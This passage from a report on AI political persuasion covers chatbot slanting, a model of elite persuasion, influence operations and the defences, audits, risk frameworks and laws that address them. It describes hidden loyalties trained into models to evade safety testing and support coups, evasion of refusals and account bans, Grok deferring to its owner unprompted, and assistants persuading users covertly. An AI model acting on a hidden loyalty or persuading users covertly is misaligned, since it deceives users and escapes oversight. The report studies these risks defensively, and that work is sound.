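5. Rivals and scrutiny do not cancel the effect.

If all five hold, a handful of companies could move public opinion without persuading anyone openly. They are not equally secure.

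About half of American adults use chatbots, but Sizov cites a Pew survey in which only 8% said they used them for election information, which is still around 20 million people. An operator could raise that number by suggesting political questions or by putting an AI answer at the top of every search page.

Grok's history supports the second premise on speed and cost, since xAI changed the chatbot's politics several times in a month by editing a few lines of its instructions. The best reply is that xAI's control was imprecise. The company wanted a less "woke" chatbot and got one that praised Hitler, while a third of its answers moved in the opposite direction from the one intended. Platformer notes that Grok has often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. But this imprecision protects users only until developers learn to control their chatbots better. Velez and colleagues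 gave their assistant a much narrower instruction, and it produced no such failures.

The experiments on overtrust found that individual users check AI output too little, but one person can expose a change that affects everybody. A New York Times reporter, for example, documented the replies about South Africa on the day they began. Such scrutiny works well against crude changes, but much less well against a slight bias in the order of arguments.

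Chatbots that slipped covert political asides into conversations for weeks barely changed people's opinions, while open conversations about politics changed them a good deal. Influence over people who didn't ask about politics therefore appears weak. People who do ask, especially about an election they know nothing about, are in a similar position to the participants in Jillian Fisher's budget experiment, who followed a biased chatbot even against their own party. Nobody has yet measured how many voters who ask a chatbot for a recommendation follow it.

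On the fifth, GPT and Grok lean in opposite directions, but their effects would cancel fully only if they had equal audiences and were equally persuasive, and there is no reason to expect either. Suppose 3 million voters use an assistant that leans left, 1 million use one that leans right, and each assistant wins over one user in 100. Then 30,000 people move left and 10,000 move right, a net shift of 20,000 to the left. It also matters who uses which assistant. If people choose the one that already agrees with them, the two slants will mostly harden existing opinions.

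Competing AI companies may share an interest in lighter regulation or in new data centres. On such questions, a user who switched from one chatbot to another might find the same slant, so competition between the companies would not help as it does in a race between a Democrat and a Republican. No published test has shown the companies tilting answers this way, but these subjects are worth testing.

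### What a ruler would do with cheap persuasion

Most writing on AI persuasion is about whether it works. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) assumes that it does and concludes that someone in power would use it for different purposes depending on whether they have a rival.

In the model, the public either supports a policy or opposes it, and an elite needs at least half the public on its side to get its way. The elite gains a benefit H whenever the policy it wants goes through. It can move opinion, but the cost rises faster than the distance, so a shift of 20 points costs more than twice as much as a shift of 10. Circumstances also change from one period to the next, and the elite may then want the opposite policy. If the cost of a shift of size x is k × x², the largest shift worth paying for in the final period is:

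Δ = √(H / k)

With H = 1 and k = 25, Δ is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If the cost of persuasion falls to a quarter of its original level, Δ doubles to 40 percentage points.

Suppose that 70% of the public supports a policy the elite also wants, with an even chance that the elite will want the reverse next year. If the elite waits and pays for a 20-point shift only if its needs change, its expected cost is half of 25 × 0.2², or 0.5. If it instead lowers support to about 63% today, the policy still passes, any shift next year would be smaller, and the total expected cost falls to about 0.33. The elite therefore pays to make the public more divided even though it already has the majority it needs.

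In Kunievsky's model, a lone elite never moves public opinion away from an even split, and it moves opinion toward that split faster when persuasion is cheaper. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull". A split near 50–50 is useful to the elite because a small push can then shift the majority to either side.

The incentives change when two opposed elites take turns in power, because an evenly divided public is easy for the next one to recapture. The elite in power may prefer to push support just beyond the distance, Δ, that its rival would pay to reverse, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". That means 70% support when Δ is 20 points and 90% when Δ is 40 points, so moderately cheaper persuasion can produce more agreement. But once k falls to 4 or below in this example, Δ reaches 50 points and no majority is safe from reversal. In Kunievsky's long-horizon simulations, semi-locks also stop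 working at low enough costs, and both elites go back to dividing the public.

The reasoning is sound given its assumptions, but one of them is hard to reconcile with the experiments. In the model, opinion stays where the elite puts it, whereas most of the political persuasion that researchers have measured faded within weeks or months. An elite that had to keep paying to hold the public at 63% would get much less insurance for its money. The model also fits governments better than AI companies, because a company with one lasting aim, such as avoiding regulation, does not need to hedge against changing its mind.

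### Hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could let people seize power without the majority support that Kunievsky's elites still need. Would-be dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. AI systems that can do those jobs would remove this dependence, which could happen in three ways. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. Someone inside a developer could give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it passes its safety tests, goes into government or military use, and later acts for that person. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them for planning, hacking and persuasion.

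A loyalty trained into a model during post-training leaves no hidden instruction for anyone to find. If well made, it would affect the model's behavior only in the circumstances it was designed for, which ordinary testing could easily miss.

Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are a weak example of an AI system showing loyalty to its owner. The model deferred to Musk on controversial questions, and according to xAI nobody had asked it to. But users could see the searches, the stakes were low, and xAI said it had dealt with the matter with a line in the prompt. A loyalty capable of supporting a coup would have to survive retraining and scrutiny from people looking for it. No public case comes close to that, and the argument that such a coup is possible depends on AI systems taking over work that armies and ministries still give to people.

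The weakness the paper describes already exists. Its scenario requires one insider, or a few, to change a widely used model without colleagues stopping them. xAI has said that this happened to Grok's prompt in May 2025, three months after an earlier unapproved change.

### What pushes back

Open-weight models reduce a developer's control the most. A company that runs its own copy doesn't have to accept a slant that the developer adds later. It can also retrain the model to try to remove an existing slant, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-6.1 Sol. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had post-trained to answer questions the original avoided.

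Anyone who can remove a slant from a model can also add one. When Anthropic found that LKM Company was using Claude to fill fake news sites, it closed the account. DeepSeek could not do the same when the Israeli firm IntelEye ran a thousand fake accounts on its model, because a developer cannot see or switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The basic-income experiment also ran largely on an open-weight DeepSeek model, so any firm with the same skills could build a system that covertly persuades people without answering to a developer.

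Open weights replace a few powerful operators, whom outsiders can watch, with many weaker ones, whom they mostly can't. This reduces the danger of one company tilting a national debate but makes small deceptions easier. How far open weights spread power also depends on what people use, and most people use the app that came with their phone or their search engine. A model that anyone may download has little effect on them unless a company builds a popular product on it. Even then, the product keeps any leanings the original developer trained in, unless the company looks for them.

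Competition and the loss of customers restrain an operator only if users dislike the slant. People in the basic-income experiment became a little less willing to recommend the assistant that argued with them, but that assistant opposed whatever each person believed, which a business would have little reason to do. A slant that flatters its audience may attract customers. The Decoder describes Grok's editorial line as tailored to the audience on X. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports that an analysis of six chatbots found clearer partisan slants in some than in others, so people who want an assistant that shares their politics can increasingly find one.

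Users can discount an open slant more easily than a hidden one. People who heard that ChatGPT was biased against their party were harder to persuade. Grok's reputation already has this effect on many Democrats, which limits Musk's reach among the voters he would most need to win over.

### Campaigns' unequal use of AI

A political party can also gain influence by using AI much more than its rival does. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and about 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) takes these figures from the fact-checking organisation Poynter.

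In a count running to October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 videos made at least partly with AI and $137 million of spending on them, or about $620,000 a video. Republicans accounted for 81% of the videos and 88% of the spending. More than 70% of the videos carried no notice that they used AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

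Most of this money presumably paid for airtime and online placement, which campaigns would have bought anyway. The count also groups together very different advertisements. One contains an artificial shot of a handshake, while in Ken Paxton's advertisement in Texas, a fake James Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented speech about God and gender.

Both parties can buy the same video generators, so the gap does not show that Republicans control something Democrats lack. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, thinks Republican campaigns moved first because their voters view AI more favorably. The gap is much smaller among political consultants. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily, compared with 49% of Democratic ones. Some of the Republicans' tools could matter more than the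 advertisements. The company Aaru builds simulated voters out of AI agents, and a campaign can poll them or test advertisements on them for far less than a survey costs. One Republican operative also expected AI agents to call voters.

The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Gemini. If the Republicans' methods win votes, Democrats can copy them by the next election, so any advantage should be brief, and there may be none. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that these ads can backfire on the candidate, partly because Americans distrust AI. Ridout worries more about voters deciding they can't believe anything, which would harm both parties.

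### Companies as gatekeepers

People at AI companies also decide how others may use their models in politics. ChatGPT declines to tell a voter whom to choose, but a developer who pays for the underlying model can get it to name a candidate. Claude refused to help the radio operation in Bangui identify supposed militants, but wrote its scripts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell quoted in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), finds it uncomfortable that companies make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

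When AI companies find influence operations, they choose which ones to make public, and they have political interests of their own. WYSU (2026) reports that political committees focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July. In June, OpenAI exposed Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for Americans' electricity bills.

OpenAI had good grounds for publishing that case. It also said that the campaign had made no meaningful breakout, which a company that only wanted to discredit opponents of data centres would not have said. Still, many Americans oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to China, and a report like this gives the industry a way to dismiss them. Outsiders could judge the report better if they knew which operations OpenAI had found and left out, particularly any that favoured the industry, but they have no way to find out.

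Threat reports cover what customers do with a model, and an operator has little reason to investigate itself in the same way. Outsiders found most of what the public knows about the changes to Grok. X users spotted the February instruction, a reporter documented the replies about South Africa, and xAI explained each change only after others had noticed it.

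## Defences and their limits

A covert campaign needs a model to write its material, a platform to carry it and readers who believe it, so a defence can act at any of these points. When the company that runs a chatbot is doing the persuading, outsiders need a way to monitor the company. Laws can apply to all of these actors, but the right to free speech limits them.

### Refusals, bans and shared evidence

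Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but people find ways around the training. Meta therefore puts separate filters around its AI products, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). The filters check both the user's requests and the model's answers, so someone who tricks the model still has to get the answer past them. Meta also monitors use for signs of abuse, though it does not apply all of these protections to every model.

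Filters work best on requests that look harmful by themselves, such as requests for malware. But most of the work in an influence operation looks like ordinary writing or translation, and the models that Chen and colleagues tested almost never declined to argue for a political side.

Companies therefore depend on investigating suspicious customers and closing their accounts. But OpenAI has found that operators may use different models at different stages of their work, so a ban may remove only one of their tools. Keeping the best models under tighter control wouldn't have helped much either, because propaganda doesn't need them. None of the influence operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 used its more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

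Companies can make a ban more effective by sharing what they found, such as web addresses and account details. Meta publishes such indicators on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Anthropic passes intelligence to authorities and other companies. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the political posts in Kenya. Nobody has measured what share of operations these efforts stop, because companies can count only the ones they catch.

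Meta also filters its training data to remove material from known influence operations. This is one of the few defences aimed at planted text, but it needs a list of known sources and doesn't cover pages that a chatbot finds through a web search.

None of this applies to an open-weight model on a private computer. Meta gives away some of its filters, including Llama Guard, but whoever runs the model can leave them out. The next chance to stop such an operator comes when their posts reach a platform.

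### Removing coordinated accounts

Meta removes networks for using false identities in a coordinated way, whatever they post, so it doesn't have to decide whether a post is true or whether a machine wrote it. Its investigators look at how accounts behave, the technical traces they leave and the links between them. A thousand accounts run by one program may share such traces even if every comment seems to come from a different person.

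Meta identified some use of generative AI in every network in the August 2026 report, from profile pictures to automated production of text and video. It still caught every network through behaviour and technical signals, and concludes that these methods remain effective.

That conclusion rests on the networks Meta caught. A network that hid its coordination well would not be in the report, so the report can't show what share of networks the methods miss. The follower counts do show that several networks had found an audience, or at least the appearance of one, before Meta acted:

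| Network | Accounts and Pages removed | Followers on Facebook Pages | Followers on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli operation, probably for several clients | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| France and Spain, probably for Russian individuals | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
| Russian state-linked group, on Armenia's election | 51 | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| Russian contractor, aimed at the EU and Ukraine | 21 | 1,300 | not given |

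The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to the size of its audience. The network in France and Spain had 38 accounts and Pages. It attracted followers partly through patriotic advertisements that avoided politics and so fell outside Meta's rules on political advertising, then posted political material to those followers. Some followers may also have been fake, since the Israeli operation ran clusters of automated accounts to make its main accounts look popular.

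Takedowns tend to move an operation rather than end it. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, buys advertisements in bulk, and Meta says it usually blocks them before anyone sees them. The campaign went quiet in late January 2026 and came back in March with advertisements about Hungary's election. In the meantime, the people behind it had started smaller campaigns aimed at countries including Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Meta accepts that disruption raises an operator's costs without stopping it for good, but higher costs matter to a contractor whose client expects results.

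Operators can also prepare for account removals. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and believes the owners were keeping them until they were old enough to look trustworthy. Meta reported them as a fraud problem, but other operators also buy existing accounts, as the Israeli firm IntelEye did for its agents.

In August, Meta had not yet seen attackers use AI agents at scale. The following month, the Times published its report on agents running hundreds of fake profiles. If agents learn to vary their timing and habits as people do, Meta's behavioural signals will get weaker, though Meta could still check where a thousand accounts connect from.

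The US government has closed several offices that worked to counter foreign influence. According to Oxford Analytica, funding for the State Department's Global Engagement Center lapsed in December 2024, and its successor closed in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence in February 2025. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which served the intelligence agencies, was due to shrink and merge into other units. Oxford Analytica expects more of the work to fall to companies and scattered agencies.

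Some government capacity remains, since US officials traced the agent-run accounts to groups in China, Iran and Israel. A platform sees mainly its own accounts, while an intelligence agency can learn who paid for them. No study has measured how much the closures reduced detection.

### Provenance marks and AI labels

Another approach is to tell people where a picture, video or text came from. A camera or image generator can attach a signed record of how it made a file, which software can later check. A generator can also hide a watermark in the pixels of an image, or in text by slightly favouring some words over others.

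Signed records and watermarks both depend on the toolmaker's cooperation, and someone running an open-weight generator can switch them off. A screenshot usually loses the signed record, and rewriting a text with another model can erase its watermark. These marks are therefore more useful for authenticating real photographs than for detecting forgeries.

Partial labelling can also mislead. Suppose half of 100 campaign videos use AI and 30% of those carry a label, which is about the highest rate compatible with the Wesleyan Media Project's count from the midterms. Then 15 videos are labelled, and 35 of the 85 unlabelled ones also use AI. A viewer who assumes that unlabelled videos are authentic will be wrong about 41% of them.

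In experiments by Gallegos and colleagues, labelling political messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. This gives reason to expect little from labels as a defence against persuasion, though they can still stop viewers from believing that a candidate really gave a fabricated speech. Labels that only disclose the use of AI also don't tell readers who is behind a message. If a marketing firm invents a hundred neighbours who oppose basic income, a label naming the firm would be more useful than one saying that AI wrote their messages.

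### Whether warnings make people judge better

Readers might protect themselves if they knew what to watch for. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning of a few sentences that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that somebody can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

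In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals to change their views. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some participants in each experiment saw the warning before the conversation. A third group in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue.

Across both experiments combined, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Telling people the direction of the argument had no detectable extra benefit, so they apparently did not need to know the chatbot's exact purpose to become more careful.

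The warnings reduced the attitude shift by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Attitudes without a warning moved by an estimated 8.4 points on average, so this reduction looks like a quarter rather than a half. The two figures probably differ because the shift without a warning varied a great deal between topics, and the percentage is calculated against each topic's own baseline. The 8.4-point average is also very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 16.3.

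The warning also came just before a conversation in which the chatbot openly argued one side. A user who sees a notice only when she installs an app may have forgotten it by the time the assistant mentions basic income. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people about a biased writing assistant in a setting closer to everyday use, and the warnings did not protect them.

A warning could reduce persuasion simply by making people doubt everything, which would be a poor result. The voter in Florida accepts 68 right answers and 14 wrong ones from her assistant. If a warning makes her reject a tenth of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones, she avoids 1.4 wrong answers but loses 6.8 right ones. To improve her judgement, the warning has to make her reject mainly wrong answers.

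Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's reported general trust in generative AI, with an estimated fall of 0.8 points out of 100. This is encouraging, but every chatbot in their experiments was trying to persuade, so they did not measure what people would accept from an honest one. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows the possible harm, because their warning about bias made a chatbot less effective at correcting people's misconceptions.

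Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, provide a more direct test, because their simulated AI gave both right and wrong advice. Participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture showed dark and light cells, and the majority colour decided the diagnosis. The AI was right about 50 of the 60 pictures, but always wrong about one type with a 60–40 split. The mirror-image type, also split 60–40, makes a good comparison because the AI was always right about it.

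In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, the warning said only that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

| Experiment | Errors when the AI was wrong: warned | Not warned | Errors on the mirror-image type, when the AI was right: warned | Not warned |
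|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("20% wrong") | 13% | 29% | 7% | 5% |
| 2 (general warning) | 17% | 30% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 (general warning) | 32% | 35% | 5% | 3% |

In the first two experiments, warned participants rejected more of the bad advice and hardly any more of the good advice, so the warnings improved their judgement and did not just lower their trust. The effects were modest. The information people received accounted for about 4% of the variation in errors in each experiment, after setting aside other measured influences (partial eta squared of 0.043 and 0.039).

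The third experiment repeated the second and found that the warning had almost no benefit while the AI was giving advice. A group that worked without AI made errors on only 4% of the same pictures, while participants who used the flawed AI did far worse even when warned.

Vicente and Matute also tested whether people kept repeating the AI's mistake after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, the error rates were 15% for warned participants, 24% for unwarned participants and 6% for those who had never had AI help. They conclude that the warning protected people from adopting the AI's bias, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not itself statistically significant.

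Their advice to emphasise errors over accuracy has a similar weakness. Students told that the AI was 80% correct made errors on 20% of the pictures the AI got wrong, compared with 13% for students told it was 20% wrong. This difference could also be due to chance.

Participants could look at the cells and see which colour was more common. This is probably why the warning, when it worked, barely reduced their use of good advice. A voter who asks about a local judge has no similar way to check the answer, so a warning can only make her less willing to believe it, whether it is right or wrong. Warnings should therefore help most when they come with an easy way to check, such as a link to the court's own record.

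### Auditing chatbots from outside

Users cannot tell whether their chatbot gives the same answer it gave last month, but researchers can find out by asking the same questions repeatedly. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) did this twice a day for 30 days before the 2026 midterms. He asked the ordinary chat apps of Mistral, Gemini and Claude, in five set-ups, to score 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial) and to rate 15 hypothetical reforms.

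The scores were mostly stable. Two different set-ups gave the same action opposite signs on the same day in only about 4% of comparisons. But Vasilyev found three occasions when a service changed with little or no sign of it in the app:

- Mistral moved his account to a new version of its app in late September. Its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale, and the average size of its scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5.
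- Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data on six days. On those days its comments were longer and it expected less from the reforms, which suggests that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name.
- Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in September. It gave a score of zero to 8% or 14% of the actions, depending on the setting, compared with at most 2.5% on other days.

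These changes show that an operator could alter a chatbot's political judgements for a week without users having any obvious way to notice, although nothing suggests that a company made them for political reasons.

The change in Opus 5 also shows the limit of publishing system prompts. Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the experiment. Publication would expose a crude instruction like the one about "white genocide" in Grok, provided that the company publishes the prompt it uses. It can't reveal a change in post-training, in the sources a chatbot retrieves, or in which model answers.

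In a larger audit, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They separated questions whose answers should change with the news from questions whose answers should not. If an answer of the second kind changes, the model or its safeguards probably changed. They found gradual drift as well as sudden shifts, some of which matched no announced update.

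These audits detect change much better than bias. In all five of Vasilyev's set-ups, the average rating was positive for the Obama and Biden administrations' actions and negative for those of both Trump administrations. These ratings may reflect a political slant shared by the models or a correct assessment of the evidence, and repeating the questions cannot show which. Vasilyev points out that models trained on similar data could make the same errors.

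An auditor also has to ask about the right subject in the right way. The assistant in the basic-income experiment argued against whatever each user believed, so an auditor who expressed no opinion might have seen nothing wrong. Cen and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding lines such as "I am a Democrat" to their questions, and every model they examined responded to these details to some degree. A better audit would use many simulated users with different opinions and long histories. It would also test the app people use, because a version sold to developers may behave differently.

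### What the companies' risk frameworks cover

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for before releasing a model. They treat persuasion very differently.

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, but removed it in 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*). The company said it would instead address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The updated framework prioritises risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits the last criterion badly because it usually works slowly and its effects often fade.

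The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a subject for research under OpenAI's framework. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

The risk has since reappeared in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. It has defined levels of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation.

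This preference for monitoring over pre-release testing makes sense for fake accounts and news sites, because ordinary models can already write their content and a test cannot predict who will use a model. It makes less sense for chatbots that persuade people directly. Researchers have measured how persuasive chatbots are in tens of thousands of conversations, and a developer could do so before release. Developers also cannot monitor how people use open-weight models, including those OpenAI has released.

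Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) sets a "critical capability level" for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Before publicly releasing a model that reaches this level, the company must show in a review that it has made the risk manageable. The definition does not specify how large a change counts as substantial.

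In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described its level for harmful manipulation as exploratory and said it had tested Gemini 3 Pro for this risk. In April it added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to catch less extreme risks earlier. The April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation.

The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy published up to early 2026 had thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and automated AI research, but none for persuasion. The company handles influence operations mainly through its usage rules and threat investigations, where they are one of seven areas of harm.

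Google DeepMind's level concerns conversations between a person and a model, while OpenAI's category emphasises organised campaigns. Both address what other people might do with a model, and neither includes a test for whether the company has slanted its own chatbot. OpenAI separately published an evaluation of political bias in ChatGPT in October 2025, but outsiders still need to run their own audits to check what a company reports about itself.

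### European law

The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system also seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

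Few cases in this field would clearly meet all these conditions. The covert assistant in the basic-income experiment was deceptive, but it barely changed opinions on average. A regulator would struggle to prove that it changed any particular decision, and would find it even harder to prove that a changed opinion on basic income was a significant harm.

The Act's other rules have arrived in stages. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone some of them:

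| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulative techniques | Since February 2, 2025 |
| Assessing systemic risks of the most capable models | Since August 2, 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from August 2, 2026 |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI, and disclosing deepfakes | Since August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
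| Strict duties for AI intended to influence elections or votes | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 |

The duty to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This is a large exception, because a fake newspaper could claim both. The strict duties for election systems apply to AI intended for use in elections, so they would probably not cover a general assistant that someone had secretly slanted.

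A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duty to assess systemic risks, and lists harmful manipulation as one of the four risks they must consider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. The code is evidently why manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's documents. But a company can satisfy much of the code by describing its own methods, so the code's value will depend on whether the Commission rejects weak assessments.

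### American law and free speech

More than half of US states have passed laws on political deepfakes. Most of these laws either require a label or forbid deceptive AI-made images of candidates in the weeks before an election. They differ in who can sue and whether they exempt satire.

In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who made a parody advertisement in 2024 with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, had sued when the state passed them. One law required large platforms to remove or label such content, and the judge found that it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The other restricted the people who distribute such content, and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

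Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban. In January 2025, a federal judge there declined to block it, mainly because Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and another challenger had waited too long to ask. The ruling did not decide whether the ban was constitutional. The judge also excluded Minnesota's testimony from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford misinformation expert. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft it, and the text cited articles that did not exist.

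Laws on chatbots mostly require disclosure. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote or sell them something. This would cover an agent posing as a neighbour, but not an assistant that everybody knows is an AI but whose operator has told it to favour a candidate.

The first free-speech objection to all such laws is that a ban on deceptive political content lets officials, who have their own interest in elections, decide what is deceptive. The US Supreme Court held in 2012 that lies do not lose constitutional protection merely because they are false, and that the usual remedy is to answer them. A broad ban is especially likely to catch satire, because a good parody is meant to resemble its target. A ban on manipulation would have the further problem that philosophers do not agree on what manipulation is.

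Listeners have rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. On this view, an American may choose to read an article from Moscow even if an AI model wrote it. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also appealed to free speech when he closed the State Department's office in April 2025, accusing it of censoring Americans.

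A campaign that writes with a model is still speaking, and its readers are still entitled to hear it, so the reply that a machine has no right to speak has limited force. That reply has some support from a May 2025 decision, in which a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, that a Character.AI chatbot's output was protected speech.

The law can target deceptive conduct without restricting opinions. Someone who pretends to be a hundred citizens misrepresents how many people agree with him, whatever he is arguing for. Meta's rule against coordinated false identities also targets conduct, but Meta is a private company and the First Amendment does not bind it. A government that enforced a similar rule would still have to leave room for anonymity. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political pamphlets in 1995, and some dissidents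 need a false name to be safe. A law could allow each person one pseudonym but forbid them to pose as many people.

Disclosure rules also restrict less than bans do, because they add information without removing any. They can still go too far, as the Californian law would have done by requiring parodies to carry a label so large that it could spoil the joke. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose when someone has paid for them to promote a political position, or instructed them to, would be easier to defend, and it addresses the concealment that matters most to the listener. Experiments suggest that it would help, because people who knew a chatbot was trying to persuade them were harder to persuade. The rule would still depend on operators telling the truth or on auditors catching those who lie, and it could do little about a foreign group running its own copy of a model.
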